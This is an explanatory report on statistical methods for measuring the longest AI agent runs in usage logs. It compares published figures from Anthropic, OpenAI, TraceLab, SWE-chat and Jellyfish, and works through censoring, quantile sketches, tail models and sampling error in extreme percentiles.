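# Estimating the extreme tail of AI agent autonomy from usage logs

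## Usage logs and the growth of the longest agent runs

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages, and continues based on the results. Companies that offer agents automatically record what their users and agents do. These records, called telemetry or usage logs, show how long each agent worked before a person stepped in, how many actions it took and, with further analysis, how risky those actions looked.

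Most stretches of agent work last a minute or so, but a few last an hour. Companies and researchers are particularly interested in the long ones because they may show how much independence people are willing to give an agent and where ordinary use is heading. They are also the hardest part of the logs to measure well because they are so rare. Statisticians have methods for rare extremes, many of which grew out of work on floods and insurance losses. The same methods apply to agents, with some awkward differences.

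### What one task leaves in the logs

A developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a checkout page that rejects valid postcodes. The agent searches the project for the code that checks postcodes, reads three files, edits one and runs the tests. A test fails, so the agent edits the file again, reruns the tests, which pass, and writes a short reply. Each search, read, edit and test run is a tool call, and the period from the instruction until the agent stops is a turn. The turn's run length is the time the agent works without human input, perhaps four minutes here, and its action count is the number of tool calls, which is eight. If the developer then asks for the same fix to the phone-number field, a second turn begins. Both turns belong to one session because the agent still has the earlier exchange to work from.

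*AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of work by cloud coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, records what the user asked for in each session, the agent's written reasoning, each tool call with its inputs and results, and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used at each step. Timestamps also make it possible to measure how the time was spent. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night of 14.6 hours in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another. Using the start and end times of every tool call, Blahunka counted time within a turn when no tool call was running as model time, and time after the agent had ended its turn as idle. Model time made up 26% of the night. This is only one developer's night, but it shows that a long stretch of agent work can consist largely of waiting, so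 it matters whether a run's length is measured in elapsed time or model time.

*TraceLab* (2026), a collection of traces from Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex, averages about 11 tool calls per request (its term for a turn) and more than nine requests per session. About one session in a hundred ran past 137 requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions per prompt and sometimes over 100. The two sources agree closely on actions per turn but differ on turns per session. Different users may explain the gap, but a few very long sessions can also pull an average well above the typical value.

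### Percentiles, exceedances and tails

A single average describes records this unequal poorly, so analysts report percentiles instead. Half the records exceed the median, or 50th percentile. One record in a hundred exceeds the 99th percentile, and one in a thousand exceeds the 99.9th. The tail of a distribution contains its rarest and largest values. Analysts can also study the tail by setting a threshold, such as 15 minutes, and looking only at the records above it, which are called exceedances.

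A made-up example shows how these measures behave. Suppose a product logs 10,000 turns in a week, with a median of 45 seconds, a 99th percentile of 8 minutes, and a 99.9th percentile of 25 minutes. A hundred turns exceed the 99th percentile, ten exceed the 99.9th, and 20 exceed a threshold of 15 minutes. Three months later, the product again logs 10,000 turns in a week. The 20 longest are twice as long as before, and the other 9,980 are unchanged.

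The 99.9th percentile has doubled from 25 minutes to 50, while the 99th percentile is still 8 minutes and the median is still 45 seconds. Those two haven't changed because a percentile depends on how many turns are longer than it, not on how much longer they are. The mean has barely changed either. If the 20 long turns originally averaged 30 minutes, doubling them adds 600 minutes in total, or less than four seconds per turn across 10,000 turns.

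### Anthropic's series

The main published series of extreme run lengths comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 18, 2026). The paper uses data from Anthropic's public API, which other firms use to build agents on its models, and from Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The researchers could not reliably link separate API requests into sessions, but they could follow work in Claude Code from start to finish. The run lengths therefore come only from interactive Claude Code sessions. Each run was timed from when Claude began working until it stopped, whether because it had finished, had asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

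The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. The seven-day rolling average of the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic gives the 99.9th percentile as about 42 minutes in a passage on other measures.

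Anthropic attributes the flat part of the distribution to growth in the number of users. New users kept arriving, and inexperienced users are less likely to let the agent run freely. Their short turns could hold the median down even while more experienced users' turns got longer.

Anthropic bases its explanation of the rise in the tail on how smooth the rise was. If run length depended only on the model's capability, the curve should have jumped at each new release, and it didn't. Anthropic suggests that, over the same period, heavy users came to trust the tool, people gave it more ambitious work, and the product itself improved. This is plausible, but the smoothness is weak evidence for it. If users move to a new model over several weeks, a jump in capability will appear on the chart as a gradual rise, and a seven-day average will smooth it further.

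The same study provides some evidence for the trust explanation. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, roughly 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without waiting for permission each time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of this increase may only reflect users eventually changing a setting, since Claude Code asks for approval by default. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. Inside Anthropic, between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is also consistent with the trust explanation, but Anthropic's staff are an unusually expert group of users.

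Anthropic calls turn duration "an imperfect proxy for autonomy" and uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. A better model may finish the same job sooner. Turns also get shorter when subagents, which are helpers, work in parallel, and when Opus 4.6 runs in a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. Harder tasks lengthen turns. The published figure combines these effects, which Anthropic says it cannot separate. Independence could therefore have grown even if run length had stayed flat, and the near-doubling of run length does not mean that independence nearly doubled. The data also cover only a few months of use of one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

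Anthropic offers two hypotheses for the decline. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and a larger and more varied population could have reshaped the distribution. People returning from the holidays may also have switched from hobby projects to more tightly bounded tasks at work. Anthropic thinks the most likely explanation is a combination of these and other, unidentified factors, but it tests neither hypothesis. The user base was already growing rapidly during the rise, so growth alone does not explain why the decline began when it did. If hobby projects lengthened the tail over the holidays, then part of the climb to 45 minutes was also seasonal.

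### After February 2026

The published series ends in February 2026. The news site The Decoder describes a chart that runs from September to February and declines slightly from mid-January. The newsletter Latent Space interpreted the last stretch as a dip when the user base doubled, followed by a rebound when Opus 4.6 was released. Anthropic's June study used other measures, mainly who makes the decisions in a session and how much work each prompt sets off. The series could be updated with newer data, since according to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the evaluation group METR received aggregate results on about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from a period in April and May that spanned a model release.

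*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, is the closest thing to a continuation of Anthropic's measurements. It collected logs from open-source developers who had opted into a logging tool, and timed Claude Code turns from the user's prompt to the agent's response between January and September 2026. The median was about 20 seconds and the 90th percentile was under a minute and a half. The 99.9th percentile over the whole period was 55 minutes, which is higher than Anthropic's 45 minutes but does not show growth. The median stayed roughly level over the nine months and the tail, in the paper's word, "fluctuates", which gives little support to its section heading about agents working autonomously for longer.

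Some fluctuation is likely because there are so few long turns. The dataset holds about 229,000 prompts, and about 69% of its sessions come from Claude Code. If the prompts divide in the same proportion and spread evenly over 39 weeks, each week has about 4,000 Claude Code turns, of which about four are above the 99.9th percentile. The sample is also unusual, since about 16% of the sessions come from the logging company's own code repository, and sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely may be missing.

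Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells analytics to software teams, reports longer runs than Anthropic does. In its Claude Code telemetry from spring 2026, the median run was one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. These durations include idle gaps and cannot be shorter than one minute, so the difference between Anthropic's 45 minutes and Jellyfish's 94 is not evidence of growth. The breakdown by model is more useful. Under Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile held at around 70 to 100 minutes. Under Opus 4.7, it began lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish concludes that the new model increased run lengths, but 90 minutes is within the earlier range, and the pattern looks more like a burst of experimenting than a lasting increase. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's account,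 in which the curve stays smooth across model releases.

OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a different quantity, the total hours of agent work that each Codex user started in a day. The total leaves out gaps of more than 30 minutes and counts every turn that runs in parallel, so it can exceed 24 hours. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been averaging about 71 hours a day, up nearly 88% since April 7. Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile rose by roughly 25% among organizational users and about 50% among individual users.

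That tail was therefore growing in the spring of 2026. But a person can reach 71 hours by running many agents on short turns, so the figure is a poor guide to how long any single agent goes unattended. Within OpenAI, the lower percentiles also grew proportionally faster than the top, the reverse of what Anthropic found for turn lengths.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of these numbers often conflate three questions: what the extreme value was, whether it is changing, and what it will become. The value for a past week can be measured, but the result depends on the clock used and the number of turns in the logs. Showing a change requires several values measured with the same clock, and a way to distinguish longer runs from chance variation and changes in who the users are. A forecast also requires assuming that whatever moved the tail before will continue to move it. A straight line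 through Anthropic's values from late September to early January would have given wrong forecasts within weeks. Anthropic could calculate the 99.9th percentile for the first week of January exactly, using every interactive turn in its logs, and still only be able to guess why it then fell.

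## What the logs record and what they leave out

Published figures on long agent runs use at least four different measures. Each is a reasonable summary of agent work, but their tails differ, and a change in the product or the model can raise one while lowering another. The way a company stores its logs can also change the tail, often by truncating or losing records of the longest runs.

### Four measures of the same work

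Suppose a developer asks an agent at 9:00 to add a search page. The agent works until 9:12 and makes 15 tool calls. At 9:05 the developer opens another session and asks an agent to upgrade a library. That agent works until 9:45 and makes 60 tool calls. At 11:00 the developer returns to the search page and asks for a small correction, which takes three minutes and four tool calls.

The three turns took 12, 40 and 3 minutes (time per turn) and 15, 60 and 4 actions (actions per turn). Active time per session is the time the agent spends working in one session, excluding the gaps between turns. It is 15 minutes for the search-page session, although that session stayed open for more than two hours. A user's total agent time per day is the sum of active time across all sessions, including those that overlap, and is 55 minutes here.

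Only time per turn measures how long an agent went without a new instruction. The daily total can rise because the developer starts more agents, and the action count can rise because the agent takes smaller steps. A stricter kind of active time leaves out waiting inside a turn. Jellyfish Research defines "wall minutes" as the full span of a turn and "active minutes" as the minutes in which the command-line program sent at least one signal that it was working. An agent that edits for five minutes and then waits two hours for a build has over two hours of wall time and perhaps five minutes of active time.

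### How the tails differ in TraceLab

The most detailed public timings come from *TraceLab*. Claude Code and Codex both keep a timestamped log of every session by default, and a group based mainly at the University of Washington gathered these logs from its own daily work. The collection covers 4,265 sessions by 43 developers using 23 models between September 2025 and June 2026. The researchers converted both products' logs into a common format with one row per step, meaning one model call plus any tool calls it triggers.

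They then divided each request's response time into model generation, when the model was producing reasoning, text or tool inputs, and tool execution, when a command or other tool was running. Codex reports how long its tools take. For Claude Code, the researchers used the time between each tool call and its result.

| Measure in *TraceLab* | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99th ÷ 90th |
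|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time per request | 38.3 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | 6.9 |
| Model generation per request | 28.8 s | 3.7 min | 13.6 min | 3.7 |
| Tool execution per request | 0.3 s | 2.3 min | 34.4 min | 15 |
| Tool calls per request | 2 | 30 | 113 | 3.8 |
| Tool calls per session | 25 | 176 | 1,438 | 8.2 |
| Model generation per session | 2.0 min | 26.7 min | 3.9 h | 8.8 |
| Tool execution per session | 14.9 s | 26.1 min | 6.9 h | 16 |
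| Elapsed time per session | 5.1 min | 5.9 h | 206.5 h | 35 |

The last column, calculated here from the published percentiles, shows roughly how fast each measure grows at the top of its range. Between the 90th and 99th percentiles, tool execution grows by a factor of 15, while model generation and tool calls per request each grow by a factor of less than four. The longest requests are therefore long mostly because of slow tools. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they took up 85% of all tool time.

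This affects which runs an analyst finds in the tail. Sorting requests by elapsed time brings up those with slow builds and test suites, while sorting by tool calls brings up those in which the agent did many separate things, which is arguably closer to independence. The two lists will overlap, but *TraceLab* does not report by how much.

Elapsed time per session is the least useful of these measures. Agents spent 92% of it waiting for the human, since people leave sessions open for days. When the researchers capped each wait at one hour, the 99th percentile fell from 206.5 hours to 27.2, although the agents had done the same work.

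SWE-chat, the dataset of open-source developers' sessions, also provides action counts. Its September 2026 release holds 1,996,558 tool calls, or about 8.7 per prompt and 111 per session, close to *TraceLab*'s averages of 10.8 and 101. Baumann and colleagues sort the calls by type, which is useful because a tool call can be anything from reading a file to pushing code to a shared repository, and an analyst may want to count only some of them.

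Action counts still partly reflect waiting. Codex moves slow commands into the background and checks on them with a tool called write_stdin, and each check counts as another tool call. Among the Codex calls that *TraceLab* could time fully, write_stdin accounted for about 61,000 of 253,000 calls and three-quarters of the total time. A slow test suite might add one action to a Claude Code turn but a dozen to a Codex turn.

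### Why TraceLab's tail is longer than Anthropic's

One request in a hundred in *TraceLab* took more than 43.9 minutes. In Anthropic's series, only one turn in a thousand was that long, even near the January peak. Runs of this length were about ten times as common among *TraceLab*'s 43 developers as among Claude Code users in general.

A difference in users alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose that a tenth of all Claude Code turns came from people who work like the *TraceLab* developers, and that nobody else's turns exceeded 43.9 minutes. The 1% of that group's turns that run longer than 43.9 minutes would then be 0.1% of all turns, making 43.9 minutes the 99.9th percentile for the whole product. This assumption is plausible because the developers are computer scientists who use agents to build and evaluate systems, and their experiments can run for a long time whether a person or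 an agent starts them.

The medians also fit this explanation. *TraceLab*'s median is 38.3 seconds, slightly lower than Anthropic's 45, so its developers did not use agents for longer work in general. But the evidence is far from conclusive. *TraceLab* combines Claude Code with Codex, includes data up to June 2026, and times some waits differently from Anthropic. Its sample of the tail is also small. At 9.2 requests per session, there are about 39,000 requests, of which about 390 lie above the 99th percentile, and two or three people who regularly start overnight jobs could have supplied many of those.

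### OpenAI's daily total

OpenAI calculates its runtime figure for Codex quite differently. Johnston and colleagues add up the durations of all completed exchanges between Codex and the model, plus the gaps between responses. They leave out gaps of over 30 minutes, when the agent is usually paused or waiting for the user. Each person's daily total covers all the turns they started that day, even if some ran past midnight. It excludes non-interactive turns, such as those launched by a batch script, and the percentiles exclude accounts with no activity that day.

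OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the 99th percentile of daily agent running time among the company's own staff at more than 60 hours. The paper gives a more precise figure of 71 hours, which is an average of about three agents running around the clock, or more than three during waking hours if the agents stop while their user sleeps.

Johnston and colleagues separately measured the largest number of turns each user had running at once during the week before June 11, 2026. They counted turns in different threads that overlapped for at least 30 seconds. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users in outside organizations never had two running at once, compared with 10.7% of users at OpenAI. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running at some point.

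The 30-minute rule is sensible for removing abandoned sessions, but it can also discard real work. An agent that waits 29 minutes for a test suite is credited with all 29 minutes, while one that waits 31 minutes is credited with none. The rule may also miss some of the waits it was meant to remove, because a Codex agent that checks a stuck command every few minutes produces responses too often for any gap to reach 30 minutes.

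### Hard cases

Anthropic does not list a pending permission request among the events that stop its turn timer. If the timer keeps running, the wait for each approval lengthens the turn, so an agent whose developer approves every command will appear more autonomous than one that runs without approvals.

Only Codex logs allow an estimate of the time spent waiting for permission, because they record both the total time between a tool call and its result and the tool's running time. *TraceLab* found that the two differed by 77.8 hours across 253,391 calls, or 18.6% of the total time. The median difference was 0.13 seconds and the 99th percentile was 10 seconds. The researchers suspect that approvals explain the larger differences, though starting a shell and other overheads also contribute. Waits for permission seem to have been short in this group, which may reflect how its members set up their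 tools.

Questions are a bigger worry. In SWE-chat, a turn continues until the agent gives its response, so a question does not end it. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, which is 30 times the number of turns in the top 0.1%. If developers took an hour to answer one in 30 of these questions, and the wait counted toward the turn's length, those turns alone would raise the 99.9th percentile to about an hour.

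In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one that had lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. In another, the agent was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing. Both runs are in the tail of wall time. Counting only active minutes would exclude most of the first run, but the second is harder to classify because the agent was doing something every ten minutes and nobody was supervising it.

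Suppose a job takes one agent an hour, and a newer version of the product splits it among ten subagents that work in parallel for six minutes each. Time per turn falls from 60 minutes to a little over six, even though the person has handed over the same amount of work. Total agent time stays at 60 minutes if the log adds up the subagents' work, and the action count stays about the same or rises slightly. Subagents are common enough for this to matter. Baumann and colleagues found at least one delegated task in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

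Model generation makes up about 41% of response time in *TraceLab*. If a model produced the same output 2.5 times as fast and the tools took as long as before, total response time would fall by about a quarter. The longest requests would shorten by a smaller proportion, because slow tools account for more of their time. The number of actions would not change, which is the best argument for reporting it alongside any measure of time.

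Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that spend most of their time asleep. An event such as an incoming message or a timer wakes the agent, which does its task, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep, in a cycle that "repeats indefinitely". Each run might last 30 seconds, which would put the agent near the median for time per turn, but it might have been running for a month since a person last gave it an instruction.

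Logs of these agents also make it harder to tell where a turn begins. The software around a model, called its harness, can send its own messages in the slot normally used for the user's words. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 252,557 sessions from Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent used mostly for communication, scheduling and other general tasks. People wrote 74.8% of the messages in the user's slot in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw. The rest included reminders, skill instructions and scheduled wake-up signals.

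An OpenClaw session averaged 22.2 tool calls. Counting every input message as a turn gives about two tool calls per turn, while counting only the messages that people wrote gives nearly seven. For Claude Code, the same two methods give about seven and nine. A definition of a turn that works well enough for a coding assistant can therefore produce a figure that is wrong by a factor of three for an agent that can start running without a message from a person.

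### Runs that the log cuts short or loses

Long runs are the most likely to have incomplete records because many products stop an agent when it reaches a limit on time, steps, or spending. If the log records that a run lasted at least 60 minutes before the system stopped it, the record is censored, meaning the analyst knows the run's minimum length but not how long it would have continued. If the logging system discards the run as a failure, the data are truncated, and the analyst may not know that the run existed.

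Censoring does not change a percentile that lies below the cut-off. If a product stops any run that reaches 60 minutes and the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes, that percentile stays at 45 as long as the log keeps the stopped runs. Discarding them lowers the percentile because the longest runs are no longer counted. The maximum and any forecast beyond 60 minutes are unreliable either way.

Leaving out runs still in progress causes a similar loss. Suppose a company exports its logs once a week and includes only finished runs. A one-minute run that starts at a random time has about one chance in 10,000 of being in progress at export, while a 12-hour run has one chance in 14. If the next export includes the run, it is only recorded late, but a dataset that ends before then is missing a far larger share of its long runs than of its short ones. OpenAI's total, which uses completed exchanges, could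 lose part of a very long exchange in the same way.

Many monitoring systems also save only a sample of their traces, which are the step-by-step records of individual runs. A random 1% sample of 10,000 turns contains 100 turns, too few to estimate the 99.9th percentile directly. Some systems deliberately keep slow or failed traces and discard ordinary ones. These samples contain plenty of long runs, but to recover the original distribution, an analyst has to weight each run according to its chance of selection, which is possible only if the system recorded that chance.

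Sampling individual tool calls overrepresents turns that contain many of them. If 99 turns have two calls each and one turn has 198, the long turn is 1% of the turns but will supply about half of a random sample of calls. Anthropic's study of public API traffic sampled this way, and Anthropic acknowledges that the results overrepresent deployments that make many calls in sequence. The usual correction is to give each call less weight the more calls its turn contains, but Anthropic could not do this because it could not tell which calls belonged together.

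### Buckets and sketches

Storing every run length exactly is practical for thousands of runs but less so for billions. One alternative is a histogram that counts only how many runs fall in each range. Suppose that, out of 10,000 runs, 30 lasted between 30 and 60 minutes and four lasted longer. The 99.9th percentile has ten runs above it, so it lies in the 30-to-60-minute bucket. Spreading the 30 runs evenly across that bucket gives an estimate of 54 minutes. In a typical tail, more of them would be near 30 than near 60, so the true value would be lower.

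The top bucket is a bigger problem because it has no upper limit. If 12 runs last longer than an hour and the last bucket is "over 60 minutes", the histogram doesn't show how far above 60 minutes the 99.9th percentile lies. Some monitoring software then reports the bucket's lower edge. A chart of the tail would rise to 60 minutes and stay there, and a reader could easily mistake the flat line for a real levelling-off.

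Quantile sketches are compact summaries designed to avoid this. The t-digest groups nearby values into clusters and stores each cluster's average and size. It keeps the clusters small at both ends of the distribution, which makes it good at estimating extreme percentiles, but it has to interpolate between clusters. If the three longest runs are 50, 90 and 200 minutes, an interpolated value can be far from the true one.

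DDSketch uses buckets whose boundaries grow by a constant ratio, which guarantees a limit on the relative error. With a 1% limit, the estimate of a true 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes is off by at most 27 seconds, and fewer than 600 buckets cover durations from one second to a full day. An error that small matters little compared with the choice of clock. An analyst can also merge seven daily sketches to get the percentile for the whole week. Averaging the seven daily percentiles doesn't generally give the weekly percentile, because the average ignores how many runs each day had. For example, one day at 100 minutes and six at 30 average to 40 minutes regardless of the number of runs.

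### Correcting for a cut-off

A cut-off can hide a heavy tail. Suppose ten runs would last 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 22, 29, 40, 67 and 200 minutes if nobody stopped them. Above 10 minutes, these durations roughly follow a power law in which doubling the duration halves the number of runs that last at least that long. If the product stops every run at 30 minutes, the log will contain seven finished runs and three entries of exactly 30 minutes.

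An analyst who treats those three entries as natural endings will see a tail that stops abruptly. The generalized Pareto distribution, the standard family for excesses over a high threshold, has a shape parameter, ξ, which is negative if the tail has a finite upper limit and positive if it follows a power law. Matching the distribution's mean and variance to the ten recorded excesses over 10 minutes gives a ξ of −0.41 and an upper limit of about 48 minutes. Two of the ten runs would have exceeded that limit, one of them by two and a half hours.

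A censored likelihood treats the two kinds of record differently. A finished run contributes the probability density at its length. A stopped run contributes the probability of lasting at least 30 minutes. If the analyst assumes a pure power law starting at 10 minutes, the best estimate has a simple form:

ξ = (sum of ln(recorded length ÷ 10) over all ten runs) ÷ (number of finished runs)

Dividing the sum, 6.68, by the seven finished runs gives a ξ of 0.95. The same formula gives 0.97 when applied to the complete lengths of all ten runs, so the cut-off barely changes the corrected estimate.

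This was possible only because the assumption of a power law supplied the missing part. Without that assumption, fitting the full generalized Pareto distribution to the same censored records gives a ξ of about 0.6, but other values fit almost as well. A tail with ξ = 1 has about 95% of the best fit's likelihood, and an exponential tail (ξ = 0) has about 87%. This fit removes the false ceiling of 48 minutes but tells the analyst very little about what happens after 30 minutes. More runs would help, although they would still all stop at 30 minutes.

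The Kaplan–Meier estimator, from the branch of statistics that deals with times until an event (survival analysis), doesn't assume any shape for the distribution of run lengths. It is most useful when runs are cut off at different times. Suppose three runs finish, at 10, 30 and 60 minutes, and a fourth hits its spending limit at 20. To estimate the share that would last beyond 30 minutes, the estimator takes each finish time up to 30, calculates the fraction of runs still going that continued past it, and multiplies these fractions. Three of the four runs continued past 10 minutes. Two were still going just before 30, and one of them continued. The estimate is therefore ¾ × ½, or 37.5%. Counting the stopped run as finished would have given 25%, and dropping it would have given 33%.

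*Long-Term Tail Modeling in Survival Analysis via Extended Generalized Pareto Distributions* (Janotti, Henriques-Rodrigues and Pedroso de Lima, 2026) points out that the Kaplan–Meier curve goes flat after the last observed ending and contains no information about the far tail. In the ten-run example, it would stay at 30% forever. Estimating the far tail requires a model, and the choice of model can matter a lot. The paper fits three versions of an extended generalized Pareto distribution to the time until bladder cancer returned in 47 patients, about 38% of whom had censored records. All three curves stayed within the Kaplan–Meier confidence bands, but the estimates of ξ were 0.23, 0.50 and 0.89.

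Far enough into the tail, about one in 20 of the cases that reach a given time will reach twice that time if ξ is 0.23, and nearly half will if ξ is 0.89. In simulations by Janotti and colleagues, the version with the least bias changed with the amount of censoring, so no single version is a safe choice. Agent logs contain far more cases than a trial of 47 patients, but the estimated tail beyond a time limit can still depend on the statistical model if no run was allowed to continue past the limit.

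Both methods also assume that being stopped has nothing to do with how much longer a run would have lasted. A fixed time limit meets this condition because it applies to every run alike. A spending limit may violate it, because it stops the runs that use tokens fastest, which may have the most left to do. Human interruptions are a bigger problem. In Anthropic's data, 17% of them happened because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". Those runs might otherwise have continued for a very long time, so treating them as typical of runs of the same age would make the tail look too light.

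An interruption counts as censoring if the analyst wants to know how long the agent would have worked if left alone, because the log doesn't record when that run would have ended. If the analyst wants to know how long an agent works before a person steps in, the interruption is the ending and needs no correction. Always-on agents raise the same choice. If a run ends only when the agent permanently stops, almost every record is censored and the Kaplan–Meier curve hardly falls. Ending a run at the next human instruction gives the analyst observed endings, provided the log records whether each message came from a person or a timer.

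Truncation is the hardest to repair. If the log in the ten-run example had omitted the three stopped runs, the analyst would have seven runs between 11 and 29 minutes and no sign of the others. An analyst who knew about the 30-minute rule could fit a power law that allows for it, but would have to infer the missing runs from the spacing of the other seven. The estimate of 1/ξ would be about 0.65 with a standard error of about 1.2, which is compatible with almost any tail. Keeping the three records, with a note that the system had stopped them, would have taken almost no effort.

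## Sampling error in an observed extreme percentile

Anthropic's series covers all interactive use of Claude Code, so it describes each past week exactly. But people use the series to learn about habits, and the same habits would have produced a somewhat different set of long turns in another week. A slow build might have finished sooner, or a developer who often starts five-hour jobs might have been on holiday. Sampling theory treats the turns in a log as one of many sets that the same behaviour could have produced. An analyst can then estimate how far the percentile would move by chance, and needs that estimate before treating a fall from 45 minutes to 42 as a change in behaviour.

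### Reading a percentile from sorted turns

To find the 99.9th percentile of 10,000 turns, an analyst sorts them from shortest to longest and takes the 9,990th, which has ten turns after it. Statisticians call the sorted values order statistics.

The true percentile, Q, is the length that one turn in a thousand would exceed in the long run. In a sample of 10,000 independent turns, the number that exceed Q follows a binomial distribution with a mean of ten and a standard deviation of about 3.2. That number falls between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. If at least four turns exceed Q, then Q is below the fourth-longest turn, and if at most 16 do, Q is no lower than the 17th-longest. The range between those two turns is therefore about a 96% confidence interval for Q, whatever the distribution of turn lengths.

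*Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) describes a large-sample version that Microsoft uses for measures such as page-loading time. For a percentile p (0.999 here) and n records, the interval runs between the ranks n(p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n)), with one added to the upper rank. For 10,000 turns, the ranks are 9,984 and 9,997, the same two turns.

A log with fewer than about 3,700 independent turns has no usable upper limit for a 95% interval for Q, because there is more than a 2.5% chance that not even its longest turn exceeds Q.

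### How the error depends on the tail

For large samples, Deng and colleagues also give the standard error of a percentile as √(p(1−p)/n) ÷ f(Q), where f(Q) is the density of records near Q. The error is large in the tail because records there are sparse. In a power-law tail, the share of turns longer than x is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), where ξ is the shape parameter that measures how heavy the tail is. Differentiating that share gives the density:

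f(Q) = (1 − p) ÷ (ξQ)

Substituting this into the standard error and dividing by Q gives the error as a fraction of the percentile itself:

relative standard error = ξ√(p ÷ (n(1−p))) ≈ ξ ÷ √k

Here k = n(1−p) is the expected number of records above the percentile. The number of sampled turns longer than the true percentile typically varies by about 1/√k relative to its expected value. In a power-law tail, a 1% change in that number moves the observed percentile by about ξ%.

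The illustrations below use ξ = 0.8, close to the value implied by *TraceLab*. Its 99th percentile of response time is 6.9 times its 90th, which gives ξ = 0.84 for an exact power law. Jellyfish Research's 99th and 99.9th percentiles imply a lighter tail, with ξ of about 0.54, which would make every error below about a third smaller.

In a log of a million independent turns, 1,000 lie above the 99.9th percentile, and the relative standard error of the observed percentile is 0.8 ÷ √1,000, or 2.5%. If the observed percentile is 45 minutes, the 95% interval runs from about 43 to 47 minutes. *TraceLab* has about 39,000 requests, so only 39 lie above the 99.9th percentile, and the error rises to 13%. Its 99th percentile has 390 requests above it and a smaller error of 4%.

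In the hypothetical product with 10,000 turns a week, the error is about 25%. A reading of 25 minutes would have an interval of roughly 18 to 56 minutes, so a reading of 50 minutes in a second week would be only borderline evidence of a change.

### When a few users produce most of the long turns

These error estimates are too small if the turns are not independent. Some developers run slow test suites or overnight jobs every day, so a log that contains one of their long turns probably contains several.

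Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates an estimate's variance. If each user has m turns, the design effect is 1 + (m−1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between turns by the same user. For a percentile, ρ is the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes for whether each turn is above the percentile.

Suppose a million turns come from 10,000 users with 100 turns each, and ρ is 0.09. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.09, or 9.9. A correlation of 0.09 is strong for an outcome this rare. If one of a user's turns is above the 99.9th percentile, each of that user's other turns has about a 9% chance of being above it, compared with 0.1% for turns in general. This would happen if about 110 of the 10,000 users produced all 1,000 of the longest turns, around nine each. Those 1,000 turns would carry about as much information as 100 independent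 ones.

A tenfold increase in variance multiplies the standard error by √10, or about 3.2, raising it from 2.5% to 8%. The interval around 45 minutes widens to about 38 to 53 minutes. The table applies the same illustrative increase to smaller logs, although the approximation is rough when k is small.

| Log | Turns above the 99.9th percentile | Error if turns are independent | Error if variance is ten times as large |
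|---|---|---|---|
| A million turns | 1,000 | 2.5% | 8% |
| SWE-chat, nine months of Claude Code | about 158 | 6% | 20% |
| *TraceLab* | about 39 | 13% | 41% |
| Made-up product, one week | 10 | 25% | 80% |

SWE-chat's 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, compared with Anthropic's 45. If SWE-chat's turns were independent, the interval would be about 48 to 62 minutes, which excludes 45. With the inflated variance, it would be about 37 to 82 minutes, which includes 45, so the two figures could easily describe the same behaviour.

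Deng and colleagues consider the simple formula of limited practical use because real users do not all have the same number of turns. They calculate the variance from each user's totals instead. For an extreme percentile, this amounts to counting each user's turns above it, subtracting the number expected from that user's total, and summing the squared differences. Dividing the sum by k gives the design effect. Suppose one of the 43 developers in *TraceLab* made 15 of the 39 longest requests, 24 others made one each, and everyone made the same number of requests overall. The design effect would be about 5.5, and the error would rise from 13% to 30%.

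The squaring gives heavy users a disproportionate effect, so even a very large log can leave the estimate of the tail uncertain. If 100 people produce 1,000 long turns, ten each, the design effect is about ten. If ten of those people produce 91 each and the other 90 produce one each, it is about 83, and the 2.5% error becomes 23%.

Spreading the sample over more people reduces the design effect. Anthropic's later study of Claude Code used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, or 1.7 sessions each. At roughly four turns per session, each person supplied about seven turns, so a ρ of 0.09 would give a design effect of only 1.5. The true design effect could be higher, because turns in the same session are probably more alike than a user's turns in general.

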